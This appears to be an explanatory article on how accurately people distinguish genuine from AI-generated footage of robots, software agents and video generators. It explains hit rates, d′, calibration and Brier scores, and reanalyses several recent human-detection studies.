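# How well the public judges whether footage of AI capabilities is genuine or synthetic

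## What is being judged and how a judgement is scored

Capability footage is video offered as evidence that an AI system or a robot can do something, such as a company's clip of its humanoid robot loading a dishwasher or a user's screen recording of a software agent booking a flight. Most viewers will never see the robot in person or run the agent themselves, so their beliefs about such machines depend heavily on this footage.

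Some of those clips are synthetic, meaning that a generative model (software that produces new images, sound or text from patterns in its training data) or computer graphics made all or most of the images. In September 2026, several viral clips appeared to show machines that cut hair automatically. According to Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), an article from a fact-checking site, many of them came from AI tools and showed no real people or situations. A viewer who mistook one of these for a recording would have believed that the machine existed based only on a generated image.

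### Two questions about one clip

People tend to ask whether a clip is "fake", a word that combines two separate questions: whether a camera recorded the clip and, if so, whether it shows what its poster says it shows.

The second question matters because of staged recordings, which are real but have been arranged, edited, sped up or made by remote control so that they suggest more ability than the machine showed. Suppose a robot folds a towel on camera while an operator in the next room moves its arms (teleoperation), and the company plays the footage at eight times its real speed and cuts the nine attempts that failed. Every frame is real, but a caption reading "our robot folds laundry by itself" is false. Warped fingers or melting objects may help a viewer answer the first question but not the second, since a staged recording contains none.

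For a clip of a robot or an agent, five outcomes are worth keeping apart.

| The clip | The viewer's verdict | Effect on the viewer's belief about the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Believes it | Credits the machine with an ability that nobody has demonstrated |
| Synthetic | Rejects it | No change, which is right |
| Genuine, and shows what the caption says | Believes it | Credits a real ability |
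| Genuine, and shows what the caption says | Rejects it | Overlooks a real ability |
| Staged recording | Takes it at face value | Credits more ability than the machine showed |

A viewer who rejects a synthetic clip should go back to what they believed about the capability before seeing it. For example, a generated video of a robot pouring tea is not evidence that robots cannot pour tea.

The staged recording in the last row shows a problem with tests in which people label each clip only as AI-generated or real. A viewer who calls that recording real is marked correct, because a camera did record it. Someone could correctly label every clip as filmed or generated and still be fooled by every staged one. The scores defined below all measure answers to the first question, and a high score doesn't guarantee a good answer to the second.

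### When the synthetic clip is the capability

The reasoning is reversed for video generators. Their product is synthetic video, so the maker of one should offer a synthetic clip as evidence, and passing off camera footage as the generator's output would be fraud.

The best-known example is a clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. Dawn (2025) described how the scene, which never took place, became an informal benchmark for the industry. In the 2023 version, Smith was blurry, his eyes were too far apart, and the spaghetti did not reach his mouth. A 2025 version from Google's Veo 3 generator had no apparent flaws. A viewer who correctly recognises the clip as synthetic learns something true about AI. The haircut clips are also quite good evidence if the claim is about video generators, though they are worthless as evidence about barber robots.

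In February 2024, Will Smith joked about the progress of AI video by posting a new clip of himself eating spaghetti. Know Your Meme's *The New 'AI' Video Of Will Smith Eating Spaghetti* (2024) reported that the new clip was real footage. The post showed the old generated clips first, and Creative Bloq reported that the real footage was captioned "AI now". Viewers who missed the joke would have mistaken the real footage for AI output and overestimated how realistic video generators were at the time.

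On 10 February 2026 the filmmaker Ruairí Robinson posted a fight scene between likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt and wrote that it came from a two-line prompt to Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's developer, ByteDance. Kotaku (2026) reported that Aron Peterson, a software developer with a background in visual effects, disputed this. Peterson said that Seedance's own website carried green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography, and inferred that the tool had laid new faces and a new background over filmed movement. Peterson also thought the clip was too good to be fully generated, because the camera shook like a handheld camera, which generators usually handle badly, and the punches did not land, as if careful stuntmen had thrown them. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* sided with Peterson but could not confirm that the stunt footage was on the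 site.

The absence of visible errors is weak evidence that a camera recorded the clip, and it gets weaker as new generators make fewer errors. A move-for-move match with existing footage would be much stronger evidence, but the claim of a match rests on Peterson's account and a side-by-side video that Peterson posted. If Peterson is right, a model drew part of the clip and people performed the rest, so asking whether it is "AI" isn't very useful. When a generator is involved, the useful version of the second question is what the user fed into the tool and how much the tool added.

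The error that leads people to overestimate AI also depends on the type of footage. With a robot clip, it is mistaking synthetic footage for genuine, and with a video generator's demo, it is mistaking filmed footage for the tool's output.

### Hits, false alarms and what accuracy hides

Researchers who test the first question show people a mixture of synthetic and genuine clips and ask them to judge each one. The answers are usually scored using signal detection theory, a framework psychologists developed for separating two kinds of stimulus, called signal and noise. Here the synthetic clips are the signal. The hit rate, H, is the share of synthetic clips that the viewer calls synthetic, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine clips that the viewer calls synthetic. A synthetic clip that the viewer calls genuine is a miss. A genuine clip that the viewer calls genuine is a correct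 rejection, because the viewer has rejected the idea that it is fake.

Take an invented viewer who judges 100 clips, half of them synthetic.

| | Viewer says "synthetic" | Viewer says "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 synthetic clips | 30 hits | 20 misses |
| 50 genuine clips | 10 false alarms | 40 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (30 + 40) / 100, or 70%.

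Accuracy is easy to understand, but it combines two separate factors. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a model in which each stimulus produces an impression of some strength in the observer, which here is how fake a clip looks. Synthetic clips look faker on average, but both kinds vary, and some genuine clips look faker than some synthetic ones. The viewer picks a cut-off and says "synthetic" to everything above it. The results therefore depend on how far apart the two sets of impressions lie and where the viewer puts the cut-off.

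The first of these is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It is the distance between the average impressions of the two kinds of clip, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the invented viewer, z(0.60) = 0.253 and z(0.20) = −0.842, so d′ = 0.253 + 0.842 = 1.095, or about 1.10. A viewer who cannot tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of zero.

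The second is the response criterion, c, which measures the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point midway between the two averages:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the same viewer, c = −½ (0.253 − 0.842), or about 0.29. The positive sign means this viewer leans towards "genuine" and wants fairly strong evidence before calling a clip synthetic. The sign can mean the opposite in other studies, because some authors leave out the minus sign, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, and some researchers may count genuine clips as the signal. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated video, uses the convention adopted here.

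A worked example from McMaster University gives z-scores of 0.842 and −0.253, which correspond to a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. As with the invented viewer, d′ is 1.095, and accuracy is 70% with equal numbers of each kind of clip. But c is −0.29, so this observer leans towards "synthetic" by as much as the invented viewer leans towards "genuine", and would catch more fake robots but dismiss more real ones.

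People with the same ability can also differ in accuracy. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people in a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and the other has rates of 98% and 50%. Their d′ is about 2.0 in both cases, but their accuracy is 84% and 74% because the second person says yes more readily.

The distinction matters when someone tries to make viewers better at spotting fakes. Suppose a warning makes the hypothetical viewer so suspicious that they judge half of all genuine clips to be synthetic. If d′ stays at 1.095, the hit rate rises from 60% to about 86%. An experimenter who counted only the fakes that viewers caught would report a large improvement, although the viewer is no better at telling synthetic clips from genuine ones and accuracy has fallen to about 68%. Wixted makes the general point that a test must include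 items of both kinds. If all the clips were synthetic, a person who always answered "synthetic" would get a perfect score.

Accuracy also depends on the proportion of clips that are synthetic. If only 10 clips in 100 were synthetic, a viewer who called every clip genuine would be right 90% of the time despite having a d′ of zero.

Sensitivity is independent of the viewer's lean only if impressions of genuine and synthetic clips both follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful. One way to avoid this problem is to show a genuine and a synthetic clip side by side and ask which is synthetic, because the viewer then doesn't have to set a cut-off. If the assumptions do hold, a viewer with a d′ of 1.095 should get about 78% correct on this test, compared with 70% on single clips.

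A hit rate of 100% or a false-alarm rate of zero corresponds to an infinite z, and short tests often produce such rates. The loglinear correction, a common solution, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of clips of each kind. A viewer who catches nine synthetic clips out of nine then has a hit rate of 9.5 / 10, or 95%. Xue and colleagues, who showed each participant nine clips of each kind, used this correction.

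### Scoring confidence

Viewers usually make a judgement with some degree of certainty, which also affects what they do next, such as sharing the clip, ignoring it or revising an opinion. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that are right. If a viewer is "80% sure" about each of fifty clips and is right about forty, those judgements are perfectly calibrated.

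"Overconfident" is a looser word. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, divide it into three:

- Overestimation is believing that one scores higher than one does. The invented viewer got 70 clips right and would be overestimating by guessing 80.
- Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher than one does, as when a viewer claims to beat nine people in ten and in fact beats five.
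- Overprecision is too much certainty in a single judgement. A viewer who is 90% certain of having scored between 68 and 72, and turns out to be outside the range half the time on such tests, is overprecise without necessarily thinking too highly of the score.

Researchers can measure each kind of overconfidence by subtraction, as Xue and colleagues do for video: the score a person expects minus the actual score, the rank a person expects minus the actual rank, and the average certainty per clip minus the share of clips judged correctly. A negative result means underconfidence. The third measure cannot separate overprecision from overestimation when a question has two possible answers because, as Moore and Healy point out, being too sure of each answer is then the same as expecting too high a total score.

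Two further scores summarise confidence across many judgements. The first is the expected calibration error, which is found by grouping judgements by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and the share it got right, with larger groups given more weight. If a viewer makes 50 judgements at 90% confidence and gets 80% right, and another 50 at 60% confidence and gets 60% right, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the error is 0.05. The score is unreliable for one person on a short test, where each group may hold only two or three clips.

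The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and the claim's actual truth, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. Saying a clip is 90% likely to be synthetic scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the clip is synthetic and 0.81 if it is genuine. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever the clips are.

Accuracy and calibration can come apart completely, as four invented viewers show. Each judges 100 clips and states the same confidence every time.

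| Verdicts right | Confidence each time | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 55 | 55% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 70 | 95% | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The viewer with 90 right is the most accurate but has the worst calibration error, because they were underconfident. The viewer with 55 right is barely better than chance but perfectly calibrated, because they said they were 55% sure. Calibration error alone would rank the second viewer above the first, even though the first would give better advice about a clip. The Brier score ranks the first viewer higher because it falls both when verdicts become more accurate and when confidence matches accuracy more closely.

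The last two rows both show the invented viewer from the earlier example, with the same verdicts but different levels of confidence. At 70% confidence, this viewer's opinion of a robot clip is useful. At 95%, the viewer's Brier score is worse than that of someone who answers "fifty-fifty" every time, because the viewer was nearly certain about each of the 30 wrong verdicts.

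## How often people are right when they judge by eye

In recent experiments, people who watch short clips one at a time, without a caption or a source, usually judge between 55% and 70% of them correctly. Averages in single experiments have ranged from 52% to 88%, depending on the generator, the subject of the clips and who was watching.

People were poor at spotting deepfakes even before the current generators appeared. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers that put human accuracy near chance. The meta-analysis came out before nearly all the models discussed below, so it is a poor guide to how well people detect their output.

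### Synthetic public speakers

DF26 is a collection of five-second clips in which one person speaks to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Shykula and colleagues started from 271 genuine clips, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to seven recent video generators. With three of the generators they also tried image-to-video, in which the generator continues from the first frame of the genuine clip.

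To test people, they ran 232 sessions with an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. Each session had 30 muted clips, half of them fake, though nobody told the volunteers the proportion. They could replay a clip up to ten times. On the DF26 clips they caught 52.6% of the synthetic ones and correctly accepted 76.0% of the genuine ones, which is a false-alarm rate of 24.0%. The measures defined earlier give:

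d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.240) = 0.065 + 0.706 = 0.77

c = −½ (0.065 − 0.706) = 0.32

These viewers had some ability to tell the clips apart and leaned towards "genuine". With equal numbers of each kind, their accuracy was 64.3%. (The answers listed generator by generator add up to a slightly lower hit rate, 51.1%, which would make d′ 0.73.)

Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the synthetic footage and mistook 24% of the genuine footage for synthetic. If they had seen no difference, the two rates would have been the same, but the hit rate was more than double the false-alarm rate. The paper, subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", describes 52.6% as barely above chance, which is the wrong comparison. The authors compare the hit rate with the false-alarm rate themselves in their supplement, when discussing the one generator that viewers could not detect.

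| Generator | Starting material | Share caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% | 1.43 |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% | 1.39 |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% | 0.92 |
| Wan 2.2 | Text | 52.1% | 0.76 |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Image | 46.0% | 0.61 |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% | 0.59 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Text | 42.7% | 0.52 |
| Wan 2.2 | Image | 33.6% | 0.28 |
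| LTX 2.3 | Image | 25.2% | 0.04 |

Every d′ value in the table uses the same 24% false-alarm rate. Each row rests on about 100 to 130 answers, so the percentages could easily be off by seven to ten points. The order in the middle of the table therefore means little, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be noise. Viewers called LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips synthetic about as often as they called genuine footage synthetic.

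The generators that people like best are not necessarily the hardest to spot. Of the seven generators, Grok Imagine had the highest rating on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, but viewers most often recognized its videos as synthetic. HunyuanVideo had the lowest rating, and viewers mistook its videos for real more than half the time.

The lean towards "genuine" may partly come from the study's design, since cruder fakes in the same session may have made the DF26 clips look more convincing. Only a third of the clips in each session came from DF26. The rest came from two collections whose fakes were made with older methods such as face swapping. The same viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in those collections, while accepting about as many of the genuine clips.

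### Runway's pass mark

Runway, which sells a video generator, published a larger test, *The Turing Reel*, in January 2026. In it, 1,043 people each judged 20 clips, ten filmed and ten made by the company's Gen-4.5 model. The filmed clips came from a stock-footage library, and Gen-4.5 made each synthetic clip by continuing from the first frame of a filmed one. All the clips were five seconds long and matched in resolution, and participants had up to ten seconds with each. Runway generated each synthetic clip once, without editing it or choosing the best of several attempts.

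Participants judged 57.1% of the clips correctly, with 58.0% right for filmed clips and 56.1% for generated ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.36, less than half the DF26 figure, and their bias (c) was 0.02, so they barely favoured either answer. The similar scores on the two kinds of clip show only this lack of bias, and not, as Runway took them to suggest, that people had no systematic strategy for detection. An expert who got 90% of both kinds right would also have similar scores.

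Runway's headline claim was that over 90% of participants "could not reliably distinguish" its output from real video. It counted people as able to tell the difference if they got at least 15 of the 20 clips right, which someone guessing at random would do about 2% of the time. Only 99 participants, or 9.5%, scored that high.

That share says almost nothing beyond the average. Suppose that all 1,043 participants had exactly the same ability, with a true accuracy of 57.1%. The chance that any one of them would score 15 or more is

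P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.571ᵏ × 0.429²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 15 to 20, or about 0.080.

About 83 people would then pass by luck, and 99 passed. A modest spread of ability would produce this small excess. The result therefore doesn't show that the 9.5% who passed were a skilled minority. It also doesn't show that the other 90% lacked skill, because a person with a true accuracy of 70% would fail this test 58% of the time.

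As a group, the participants did slightly better than guessing. They averaged 57.1% correct over more than 20,000 judgements, which is too many for the difference to be luck.

Runway has an obvious interest in the less accurate interpretation of its test, because a claim that people can't tell its output from filmed footage is good advertising. It published the test in the week it released image-to-video for Gen-4.5. This doesn't invalidate the data, since the sample was large and the design was sensible in most respects. But Runway chose the source clips, the pass mark and the wording, and only the average accuracy is much use to anyone else.

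*Avatar V* (2026) describes a system that generates video of a person from a reference recording. Annotators saw a generated clip next to the matching real recording and picked the real one 77.8% of the time. The paper emphasizes that at least one of three annotators chose wrongly in 61.1% of cases. With three independent judges who are each right 77.8% of the time, that would happen in 53% of cases even if no clip were especially convincing. Pairs are easier to judge than single clips, so 77.8% corresponds to an accuracy of only about 71% on single clips (d′ of about 1.08).

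### Why the averages differ

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips, half of them genuine, to 87 people who had no professional experience with AI, computer graphics or video. Five designers had made several candidates for each synthetic clip and kept the best. Participants were right 60% of the time overall. They correctly judged 64% of the genuine clips, 79% of the image-to-video clips, 49% of the outpainted clips (real footage extended beyond its original frame) and 43% of the text-to-video clips.

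Viewers called about 57% of the synthetic clips and 36% of the genuine ones AI-generated, so fewer than half of all their answers were "AI". These averages suggest a slight bias towards judging clips genuine, whereas the paper concludes that viewers are biased towards suspecting AI.

In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 people on five-second clips without identifiable humans, such as a lit match going into a glass of water. The synthetic versions came from Google's Veo 3.1. Average accuracy was 66.4%, and 36 of the 40 participants scored above 50%.

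Putting the four experiments on the same scale changes their order.

| Experiment | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, DF26 clips | 52.6% | 24.0% | 64.3% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Runway | 56.1% | 42.0% | 57.1% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 57% | 36% | 60% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Shi and colleagues, physical scenes | 63.8% | 31.0% | 66.4% | 0.85 | 0.07 |

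The DF26 viewers caught the smallest share of fakes, but Runway's test was harder because its participants rejected so much genuine footage. These d′ values are approximate because they come from rates pooled over all viewers, but all four groups are still well below the invented viewer's 1.10. Xue and colleagues' viewers, who were right 62.5% of the time, fall in the same range.

**The generator and its starting material.** In DF26, starting from a real first frame made videos harder to detect for two of the three models tested with and without one. Sarfraz and colleagues found image-to-video clips the easiest to spot, but they used a different model for each technique, so the difference may come from the model rather than the technique. Their image-to-video clips came from an early version of LTX, the model family that was best at fooling people in DF26.

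Studies also disagree on whether commercial models are harder to spot than open ones. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers recognised 68.6% of the clips from open-source models as synthetic and 52.9% of those from closed-source models, with only 40.7% for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. In DF26 the pattern was reversed, with about 41% recognised for open models and 65% for commercial ones. A likely reason is that Liang and colleagues gave every model a real first frame, while the commercial models in DF26 worked from text alone. The results for Kling, which appears in both tests, fit this explanation. Reviewers caught 45.1% of its clips when it had a real frame and 58.5% when it had only text.

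Studies disagree about which subjects are easiest to judge. Runway's participants did best on faces, hands and human actions (58–65%) and fell below chance on animals and architecture (45–47%). A score below 50% means that the generated clips looked more real than the filmed ones. In *Seeing is no longer Believing* (Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Maastricht University, participants got only 48.2% right on human faces, but 61.9% on crowds and 52.4% overall. Sarfraz and colleagues found that natural scenery confused viewers most, and viewers accepted only about 48% of the genuine landscapes as real. Each category has few clips, so a couple of odd ones can move the score, and I would not trust any ranking of subjects yet.

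A poster who wants to deceive people can generate twenty versions of a clip and upload the best. Runway's single-attempt rule measures typical output, which is easier to catch than the version such a poster would choose. Liang and colleagues found that all five reviewers labelled 633 of the 16,056 generated clips real. That is only about 4%, but anyone who can keep generating clips can find one that convincing.

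**Viewing time.** Most test clips last five to ten seconds. In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed every clip twice before asking for a verdict, and accuracy was 78.4%. Viewers in the earlier experiment saw each clip once and got 70.8% on the same type of physics scene. A second look probably helps, but the follow-up had no group that watched only once, and the people and clips were different. Research on still images of faces suggests that extra time helps only when there are visible flaws to find. *Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?*, a conference study, varied viewing time from a sixtieth of a second to a full second. Longer viewing improved detection of swapped faces but not of faces made entirely by the StyleGAN model.

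Across all the clips in the DF26 sessions, wrong answers took longer than correct ones, with a median of 8.7 seconds compared with 6.5, presumably because people lingered over the hard clips.

DF26 and the tests by Sarfraz and Sprenger used silent clips, so viewers couldn't use sound as a clue. Xue and colleagues noticed that the clips they made with Sora 2 and Veo 3 often had obvious mismatches between sound and picture. In *Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), 36 people tried to pick out the synthetic clip from pairs, and they were least accurate when they had only the sound.

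These experiments mostly used clean copies with matched resolution. Platforms compress clips, and a clip that has passed through several of them has lost fine detail. This can hide the flaws in a synthetic clip and make a genuine one look smeared. I expect d′ to be lower for such clips, but it is unclear by how much.

Half the clips were synthetic in all four experiments in the table. If only 10 in 100 were synthetic, and viewers flagged synthetic and genuine clips at the same rates as in DF26, they would correctly flag about 5 synthetic clips and wrongly flag about 22 genuine ones, so about four out of five clips they called fake would be genuine. Viewers who knew that fakes were rare would presumably be less suspicious and miss more of them.

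### The exception: ASMR clips

People did much better than this in one experiment with ASMR videos, which are close-up recordings of quiet sounds and small actions, such as tapping, whispering or slicing soap, that many people find relaxing. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked ten annotators to judge whether such clips were real or AI-generated, with sound where it was available. Average accuracy was 87.5%, ranging from 81.25% on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast to 91.25% on clips from two open models. An earlier version of the paper, *Video Reality Test*, reported 89.11%, according to Neurohive's *AI Models Are 13% Worse Than Humans at Detecting Generated ASMR Videos*.

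Several things could explain the gap. Some of the ten annotators were researchers who work on video generation, and ten people is a small group. Errors are also easy to notice in this kind of footage. In one synthetic clip, a tomato kept its shape after a knife had sliced it, and in another, the knife went into the person's hand. Sora 2 often added human speech instead of the object's sound.

The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues say that they sampled equal numbers of real and generated clips for the annotators, and they report that people reached 81.25% accuracy and an F1 score of 64 on the Veo clips. F1 combines the share of targets that a judge finds with the share of the judge's "found" verdicts that are right. With an even mix, 81.25% accuracy implies an F1 of at least 77, so the two figures cannot both describe an even mix. If synthetic clips were the minority,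 an annotator could have reached much of that accuracy by answering "real" most of the time. The true advantage on ASMR clips is therefore uncertain, though it would be surprising if there were none.

### What viewers look at

When Shi and colleagues asked their 40 participants how they had decided, 25 described a logical approach, such as checking whether objects obeyed the laws of physics. The other 15 went by a general feeling, with comments such as "Everything looks too perfect". The logical group looked at more points and moved their eyes in shorter steps.

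Judging footage to be fake because it looks "too perfect" is risky. Participants in that experiment were right on 70.8% of the plain physics clips but only 62.0% of the clips based on professional stock footage. Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers rejected about half of the genuine landscapes. A robotics company filming a product launch can pay for professional lighting and a steady camera, so its genuine footage may look polished too.

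Klein and colleagues tracked viewers' eyes and found that unnatural body movement drew more attention than flaws in texture.

In an eye-tracking experiment by Shi and colleagues, participants watched 20 clips and described each in a sentence, then watched 20 more and said whether each was AI-generated. During the detection task, their eyes rested for less time on each point of the synthetic clips and jumped further between points. One clip showed a burning stick popping a balloon, while elsewhere in the frame a single stick on a rotating device turned into two. Participants watching for content looked mostly at the balloon, while those looking for signs of AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the device.

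Judging correctly depended partly on where viewers looked. In another clip, an orange ball rolled quickly across the frame while a tennis ball slowly changed from green to brown. Viewers who thought the clip was real had looked more at other areas than at the tennis ball.

The experiment with two viewings shows a similar shift. On the first viewing, people looked roughly where attention-modelling software predicted, usually towards the main movement. On the second, their gaze strayed further from the prediction. In one clip, a drinks dispenser filled a glass. Viewers first watched the stream of liquid, but the second time they looked more at the level in the dispenser, which never dropped.

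Shi and colleagues suggest that merely knowing a video may be synthetic turns passive watching into a search for errors. Their design does not fully show this, because participants in the second part had explicit instructions to find AI, which is a stronger push than background awareness, and that part always came after the first. The result does suggest that people are less accurate during ordinary scrolling than in the laboratory, since someone following the action may never look at the part of the picture that shows the clip is synthetic.

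The two experiments gave different results on whether people look at synthetic video differently from real video, regardless of what they believe it to be. In the earlier one, gaze hardly differed between real and generated clips and depended more on what the viewer believed. In the follow-up, viewers' eyes rested about 20 milliseconds longer on points in the generated clips, even on the first viewing. Such differences are far too small for viewers to notice in themselves.

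### Whether practice helps

None of these experiments trained people and then tested them again, and Sarfraz and colleagues leave whether training helps to later research. The available evidence compares people who had no special training. According to the University of Florida (2026), participants in one of its studies were better at spotting deepfake videos if they scored higher on analytical thinking and internet skills, and worse if they were in a good mood. That doesn't show that teaching those skills would improve anyone's judgement.

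Training might work, because the flaws in the examples above are easy to see once someone points them out, and viewers who look twice seem to find more of them. But lessons about particular flaws go out of date. Sarfraz and colleagues' participants caught 79% of clips from LTX's image-to-video model in 2025. In DF26, with different people and different scenes, viewers caught 25% of the clips from a version released in March 2026. A course based on the older model's flaws would have taught people to look for flaws that had largely disappeared.

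A general habit, such as rewatching a clip and checking objects away from the main action, should last longer. To find out whether it works, researchers would need to test people on both genuine and synthetic clips, including some from a generator not used in the training.

### Robots and software agents

None of the experiments described here were designed to test footage of robots or software agents, so any accuracy figure for capability footage is an extrapolation.

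The closest match to robot footage is the work on physical scenes, such as rolling balls, pouring liquids and bursting balloons. Robot clips also show objects moving and touching, and generators can make the same kinds of mistake in them. A cup might change shape in a gripper, or a plate might disappear from a rack. The moving arm will draw viewers' attention, as the balloon did, so it helps to check the objects around it. On this basis I'd guess, with low confidence, that people who see a short robot clip once and know it may be synthetic are right about two times in three.

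Unnatural movement stood out to Klein and colleagues' viewers, but this cue probably does not carry over to footage of humanoid robots. People have a lifetime of experience with how human bodies move, and hardly anyone has comparable experience with humanoid robots. A generated robot that moves oddly may pass as real because viewers expect robots to move oddly. A real one that moves stiffly, or unusually well, may look like computer graphics. Both errors would lower d′, and the second would raise the false-alarm rate.

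The image-to-video results are more worrying. The clips in DF26 that viewers could not tell from real footage were generated from a still image used as the first frame, and anyone can do the same with the many photographs that robotics companies publish of their machines.

Screen recordings of software agents differ even more from the footage in these experiments. They show no bodies, gravity or camera movement, so the physical cues that viewers used in these tests would not help. A forger also does not need a video generator to make one, because a short script can move a cursor and fill in a form.

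Real demonstrations also differ from test clips in length and context. A company's video may last several minutes, which gives viewers more chances to notice an error, although a reposted excerpt may last only a few seconds. Either usually comes with an account name and a caption, and often with comments from people who have looked closely. The experiments removed this context to measure how well people judge by eye alone. Viewers who can check who posted a clip should do better than these averages, unless the poster is trying to deceive them.

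## How sure people are and how sure they should be

Viewers who misjudge one clip in three face limited harm if they know roughly how often they are wrong, because they can treat each judgment as tentative and wait for better evidence. Their errors do more harm when they are sure of their judgments.

Xue and colleagues tested whether viewers know how well they can tell filmed video from generated video. In November 2025 they showed 973 US adults 18 silent clips each, nine filmed and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The clips were about seven seconds long and showed ordinary scenes related to health, the environment or entertainment, such as a hurricane seen through a car windscreen. Each generated clip had a filmed counterpart on the same topic, and nobody saw both. Before starting, participants guessed how many of the 18 they would get right and where they would rank among 100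 American adults. After each clip they judged whether it was filmed or generated, rated their certainty from 0% to 100%, and said how likely they were to share it with family or friends.

### Averages that nearly match

Participants expected to get 61.9% right and got 62.5%. Their certainty about individual clips averaged 63.7%, so the group as a whole was almost perfectly calibrated on both measures.

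Participants were less accurate about their rank. On average, they claimed to be better than about 63 people in 100, which is 12.8 percentile points above the true average of 50. The comparison is slightly unfair, because participants compared themselves with American adults, while the researchers ranked them against other participants. People who take online studies may well be better than most at spotting AI video, so some of them may have been right to rate themselves highly.

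The good averages hide large errors in opposite directions.

| Participants, by score | Verdicts right | Average certainty | Rank they claimed | Rank they earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 45% | 62% | 59 | 13 |
| Lower middle | 59% | 62% | 60 | 40 |
| Upper middle | 69% | 65% | 66 | 67 |
| Highest quarter | 82% | 67% | 67 | 90 |

The least accurate quarter of participants were 17 points more certain than their results justified, and the most accurate quarter were 15 points less certain. These errors mostly cancelled out in the average across all participants, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. The most accurate quarter scored 37 points higher than the least accurate, but were only five points more certain.

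Xue and colleagues compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overrate themselves most, but luck explains a good part of it. If every participant had the same true accuracy of 62.5%, chance alone would spread the scores on an 18-clip test with a standard deviation of √(0.625 × 0.375 / 18), or 11.4 points. The actual standard deviation was 13.7 points, which suggests that luck produced roughly two-thirds of the variance. On a second test, the lowest quarter would probably score about 57% and the highest about 69%, leaving the lowest quarter about five points too certain and the highest close to calibrated.

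### What misplaced certainty costs

The Brier score puts a price on these errors, and always answering "fifty-fifty" would earn 0.25. For the lowest quarter, with 44.9% of verdicts right and an average certainty of 62.1%, the score is

0.449 × (1 − 0.621)² + 0.551 × 0.621² ≈ 0.28

These participants would have done better to admit that they had no idea. The same sum for the highest quarter gives about 0.17.

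Both figures use each group's average certainty for every judgement, but certainty varied from clip to clip, with a standard deviation of about 24 points. This variation improves the score if people are surer when they are right and worsens it otherwise.

Xue and colleagues took the certainty of each of 17,514 judgements and subtracted 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference had a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.518. The Brier score is the average square of that difference, so the published figures give a score of 0.518² + 0.012², or 0.27, for the whole sample. People's average certainty almost exactly matched their accuracy, but as a group they still did worse than someone answering "fifty-fifty" every time, who would score 0.25.

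The reason is that their certainty hardly tracked whether they were right. The variance of a difference depends on how closely its two parts move together:

0.518² = 0.236² + 0.484² − 2 × covariance

Viewers who felt very sure about a clip were only slightly more likely to be right than those who felt unsure. The correlation between certainty and correctness was about 0.09, based on a covariance of about 0.011 and standard deviations of 0.236 for certainty and 0.484 for correctness.

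The way people used the scale may explain some of this. With two possible answers, a certainty below 50% makes no literal sense, because the viewer should switch to the other answer. Yet some participants entered 0%, presumably to mean that they were guessing.

People were more certain about generated clips (65.4%) than about filmed ones (62.0%), although they judged the filmed ones a little more accurately. The gap between certainty and accuracy was widest for generated scenes of the environment, where people were 63% certain and 54% accurate.

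### Who is too sure, and what they share

Overprecision, or too much certainty in single judgements, was associated with greater willingness to share. Participants rated their willingness at an average of 2.44 on a seven-point scale. Those one standard deviation higher on overprecision scored 0.33 points higher, controlling for personal characteristics and the other two forms of overconfidence, overestimation and overplacement. Each of those two was also associated with willingness to share when analysed alone, but not once the model included overprecision.

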